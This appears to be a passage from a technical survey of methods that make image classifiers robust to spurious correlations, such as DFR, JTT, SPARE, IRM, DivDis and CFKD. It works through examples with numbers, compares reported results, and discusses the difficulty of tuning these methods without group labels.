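*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2023) introduced Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which changes only the last layer of a network. In an image classifier, this layer computes a weighted sum of features that earlier layers extract. Suppose the weight is 1 for "looks like a waterbird" and 3 for "water in the background", and each feature is +1 or −1. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the network classifies it as a landbird. DFR keeps the earlier layers and retrains the last one on a set with equally many pictures of each combination of bird type and background, so that the background doesn't predict the bird type.

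This works only if the earlier layers have learned to recognise birds. They evidently had on Waterbirds, because DFR achieved a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% and an average accuracy of 94.2%. The balanced pictures came from a held-out set a quarter the size of the training set.

Delzer and Bender tested DFR with far less data. For most of their datasets, they retrained the last layer on 32 pictures from the original training set. The network usually classified all 32 correctly before retraining, so the loss was already almost zero, and worst-group accuracy on the bright and dark squares rose only from 1.8% to 4.8%. DFR did much better on microscope images of ovarian follicles, raising worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. For that dataset it had 93 pictures per group, and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. Held-out pictures would probably have helped on the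 other datasets, but Delzer and Bender wanted every method to use the same data.

### Where in the network the shortcut is

Tsoy and Konstantinov examined how many of the extra errors come from the last layer. They divided each network into six consecutive blocks, with the final layer as the sixth, and trained some blocks on pictures with random backgrounds and the others on skewed pictures. The table gives ResNet-18's error rate on random backgrounds when the skewed pictures had the 99.6% match. The three middle values are calculated from each block's reported share of the extra errors.

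| Blocks trained on skewed pictures | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Last layer only | about 2.2% |
| First four | about 2.9% |
| All but the last layer | about 7.5% |
| All six | 18.2% |

Training the last layer on clean pictures removed two thirds of the extra errors here, and between 67% and 88% across all four architectures and three datasets. Also training the second-to-last block on clean pictures removed most of the remaining errors on Waterbirds. Training the last layer on skewed pictures did almost no harm if the earlier blocks had learned from clean ones.

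Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcuts are spread across the network. Earlier blocks mostly encode the cue, while the last ones mostly lose the core features. This supports DFR as a partial repair and suggests that retraining one more block could help. But the experiment doesn't test DFR directly, because the last layer was trained alongside the others and on a full training set of clean pictures.

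The best layer to intervene in also varies. Networks encoded a watermark in earlier layers than a person's gender, and the layer also depended on the architecture. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore recommend choosing layer-by-layer repairs separately for each dataset and architecture.

One can also remove the cue from the network's activations. P-ClArC, one of the methods that Delzer and Bender tested, first estimates the direction v in which the activations shift when the cue is present. With v scaled to length 1, it replaces each list of activations a by

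a − v · (v · (a − z)),

where z is the average for pictures without the cue. All pictures then have the same value along v, so the later layers can't use it. A related method, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to a change along v. Both methods need to know which pictures have the cue, and P-ClArC can also damage the core features if their direction overlaps with v.

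For the squares, P-ClArC worked best right after the first convolutional layer. For faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender, it worked best at the fourth layer in one version of the dataset and at the sixth in another.

### Using early mistakes as group labels

Just Train Twice (JTT), a method by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), uses a network's early mistakes to find the minority pictures. It trains a first network briefly and collects the training pictures it gets wrong. It then trains a second network on a dataset that repeats those pictures many times. The method assumes that networks learn the cue first, so that most early mistakes are exceptions to it.

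Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures, and colour matches the label in 95% of them. If the first network follows colour exactly, it gets the 50 exceptions wrong. Including each exception 19 times gives 950 copies, equal to the number of majority pictures, so colour no longer predicts the label.

If the first network gets only 30 of the exceptions wrong, along with 40 majority pictures that are hard to recognise, the cue still holds for 74% of the dataset after the same repetition. If the first network trains long enough to memorise every picture, it makes no mistakes, and JTT has nothing to repeat. Pictures with wrong labels are another problem, because JTT repeats those too.

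On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy and 93.3% average accuracy. It was trained without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used some to choose when to stop training the first network and how many times to repeat the pictures.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) argue in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that methods relying on the network's mistakes often take minority pictures for majority ones, and so must give the few exceptions they do find a very large weight. Their own method, SPARE, instead groups the pictures of each class by the network's scores in the first few passes through the data, then samples the smaller clusters more often.

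They prove that, in two-layer networks, these early scores separate the groups if the correlation is strong enough. With 500 cats, 500 dogs and the 95% cue, if the core feature and the colour are equally prominent, their early effects are proportional to 0.50 and 0.45. The score of a blue-cornered dog is proportional to their sum, 0.95, and that of a red-cornered dog to their difference, 0.05. If the cue holds for only 60% of the pictures, these scores are proportional to 0.6 and 0.4, and random variation can easily hide the gap.

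SPARE doesn't need group labels for tuning. In one test on part of ImageNet, which had no such labels, its accuracy on minority groups was up to 23.2% higher than that of competing methods. The paper's figures for its largest gain in worst-group accuracy range from 21.1% in the abstract to 42.9% in the introduction, and a largest gain is a poor guide to what a new user should expect.

### Keeping only the hardest pictures

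If exceptions are hard to learn, training on the hardest pictures should reduce the correlation. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, a study of methods that shorten training by discarding most of the data. One measure of difficulty, EL2N, is the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With two classes, a picture's EL2N is 0.14 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 1.27 if that probability is 10%.

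The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data. The balanced subsets were chosen using group labels and had equal numbers of examples from each group, as far as the group sizes allowed.

| Dataset | Random | Balanced | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST digits | 62.0% | 84.4% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| UrbanCars, with several cues | 16.8% | 50.4% | 23.2% | 7.2% |
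| MultiNLI, pairs of sentences | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

Selecting the hardest examples gave higher worst-group accuracy than selecting a random subset on six of ten datasets, the same on one and lower on three. On CelebA, the easiest examples did best, contrary to the theory. Using group labels to balance the subset didn't always improve on random selection either.

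Weakening the correlation is not enough. Very small subsets of the hardest examples had the weakest correlation, yet often gave poor worst-group accuracy. When Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of pictures from each group, choosing the hardest ones in each group gave results no better than choosing at random, and often worse. The hardest examples include mislabelled and very unusual ones, and a small dataset has few others to offset them.

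### Larger learning rates

Raising the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, may give more influence to training examples where the shortcut fails, without anyone having to find them. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues report that large learning rates reduced reliance on spurious cues in many datasets and architectures. The datasets included digits whose colour was misleading in 2.5% of training pictures, and digits stacked with objects, where the digit was misleading in 10%.

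They attribute part of the effect to confident mistakes on the exceptions. If the cue gives every picture a score of size γ, an exception has e^γ times as much influence as a majority picture, which is about 2.7 times for γ = 1 and 148 times for γ = 5. With the 95% cue there are 19 majority pictures for each exception, so at γ = 5 the exceptions together have almost eight times as much influence as the majority.

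A larger learning rate is easy to try when the data include exceptions to the shortcut, but it doesn't reliably remove the shortcut. Shah and colleagues tried many learning rates on their artificial data, and none removed it. Abbe and colleagues found that large rates could make a network depend more on a bit that never varied. Changing the rate also adds no information about a cue that always matches the label or a pixel that never changes.

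### When the pictures come from several sources

A spurious correlation may be stronger in one hospital's data than in another's, while the signs of disease stay the same. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses such differences. It aims for features on which the same final classifier is the best possible one for every source. A practical version minimises

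Σ over sources e of [R_e + λ · s_e²],

where R_e is the average loss on source e. The number s_e is the rate at which R_e changes if all of the network's scores are multiplied by a factor slightly above 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if no source would gain from scores that were all slightly larger or smaller.

Suppose the pixel's colour matches the animal in 95% of the pictures from one camera and 80% of those from another. A classifier that uses only colour does best with scores of size ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the first camera and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for the second. No single size is best for both, so IRM penalises the colour rule. A feature that is equally reliable for both cameras avoids the penalty.

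If the match is 95% for both cameras, relying on colour incurs no penalty either. IRM therefore needs sources that differ in how reliable the cue is, and it can't help if the corner was red in every picture from both cameras. A large network can also memorise the training pictures, which brings every loss, and therefore the penalty, close to zero.

Ordinary training (ERM) has often done as well as these methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared them on seven datasets and found carefully tuned ERM among the best. Delzer and Bender cite this and four other independent comparisons, which had mixed results, with ERM sometimes matching or beating the newer methods. One likely reason is that ERM also benefits from having several sources. For example, pooling equal numbers of pictures from the two cameras lowers the cue's reliability from 95%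 to 87.5%.

### Classifiers that disagree

If the cue matches the label in every training picture, Group DRO, DFR and JTT have no exceptions to use. One can instead train several classifiers that all fit the training data but give different answers on new, unlabelled pictures. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the classifiers disagree and keeps the classifier that does best on them.

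DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* by Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), does this with one network with several final layers, called heads. Training rewards the heads for making statistically independent predictions on the new pictures, and keeps the proportions of cats and dogs that each head predicts close to those in the training data. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) trains classifiers one after another and rewards each for disagreeing with the earlier ones.

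With a perfect cue, the training data contain only red-cornered cats and blue-cornered dogs. Four rules fit:

| Rule | Cat, blue corner | Dog, red corner |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat or dog" | cat | dog |
| Colour alone | dog | cat |
| "Dog" only for dogs with blue corners | cat | cat |
| "Cat" only for cats with red corners | dog | dog |

The first two rules disagree on both new kinds of picture. So do the last two, though neither is the intended concept. DivDis's extra requirement helps exclude the last two. If the new pictures have random corner colours and half show cats, the third rule labels 75% of them "cat" and the fourth labels 25%. Only the first two rules keep the training proportion of one half. One labelled picture of a blue-cornered cat then shows which of those two is right.

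Real classifiers also make mistakes unrelated to the shortcut, so a single labelled picture may favour the wrong classifier. If the better of two classifiers is right on 90% of the pictures on which they disagree, labelling five of those pictures and choosing the classifier that is right on more of them will pick the better one about 99% of the time.

If every corner was red in training, one labelled picture with a blue corner is again enough to distinguish "cat or dog" from the XOR rule. But if all the new pictures also have red corners, the two rules give the same answers, and labelling more pictures won't help. The method therefore needs new pictures in which the pixel varies, although nobody has to know which pixel it is. If only 1% of the new pictures have blue corners, the rules disagree only on that 1%, which may be hard to notice among disagreements about blurred or half-hidden animals.

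Classifiers can disagree without any of them having learned the intended concept. The sixteen rules on snout, ears and pixel form eight pairs whose two rules give opposite answers on every blue-cornered picture, and only one pair includes the intended concept. The method still depends on the network's tendency to learn simple rules, and on training enough classifiers.

Teney and co-authors proposed a version that doesn't need new pictures for training. It trains a set of classifiers on the same data and penalises them for being sensitive to the same pixels in the same way. If a cue in the corner of the picture predicts the label perfectly and one classifier depends on it, another has to use something else, such as the animal. Someone still has to choose between the classifiers, which takes either knowledge of the task or labelled pictures in which the correlation doesn't hold.

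### Asking an expert about edited pictures

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates counterexamples by making the smallest realistic edits that change the network's prediction. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether each edit has changed the object itself. For example, if turning the corner of a cat picture from red to blue changes the prediction to "dog", the teacher labels the edited picture "cat". CFKD then adds it to the training data and retrains the network.

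In principle, this works for a perfect cue and requires no group labels, but it would probably miss a constant pixel.

CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of nine datasets in Delzer and Bender's comparison. But Bender is one of its inventors, and the teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, an advantage the other methods lacked. CFKD also made four edited versions of each picture, so for a dataset of 1,000 pictures, a human teacher would have to judge 4,000. If the cue were already known, labelling it in the original 1,000 would be less work.

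### Choosing the settings without group labels

Without group labels for tuning, these methods can keep part of their gain, but not reliably. Engineers usually choose each method's settings by accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of labelled pictures. If colour also predicts the animal in 95% of those pictures, a network that follows colour scores 95% and one that recognises animals with 92% accuracy in every group scores 92%, so choosing by average accuracy brings the shortcut back.

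Choosing by worst-group accuracy avoids this only if there are enough minority pictures. Most of Delzer and Bender's validation sets had two pictures in each minority group. If there are two such groups, a network that is right on only 30% of minority pictures still has a 0.8% chance of getting all four right. If engineers try 100 settings this bad, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 56%.

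This problem affected the results. On one of the hair-colour datasets, P-ClArC did best on the validation set when applied at the first layer, although applying it at the sixth gave the best test results. The simpler methods were less affected because they had fewer settings to choose from.

Delzer and Bender also trained and tuned the methods with group labels they inferred from clusters of heat maps. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the five datasets where this was possible.

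| Method | True group labels | Inferred group labels |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22% | 22% |
| DFR | 44% | 39% |
| Group DRO | 51% | 49% |
| P-ClArC | 52% | 41% |
| RR-ClArC | 58% | 48% |
| CFKD (uses no group labels) | 64% | 64% |

With inferred labels, the first four methods kept between 63% and 91% of their gains. This range probably overstates what they would keep in practice, because it excludes the four datasets on which the clustering failed.

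The results were also more erratic than the averages suggest. On photographs of smiling faces, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with the inferred ones, even though many of the inferred labels were wrong. CFKD chooses its settings without group labels, by how often the teacher agrees that an edit changed the object. But on one set of tissue images it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42% to 36%, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

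A modest number of labelled exceptions to the shortcut would make tuning much more reliable. The standard error of the accuracy measured on a minority group can be as large as 35 percentage points with two pictures from that group, but is at most 5 points with 100.
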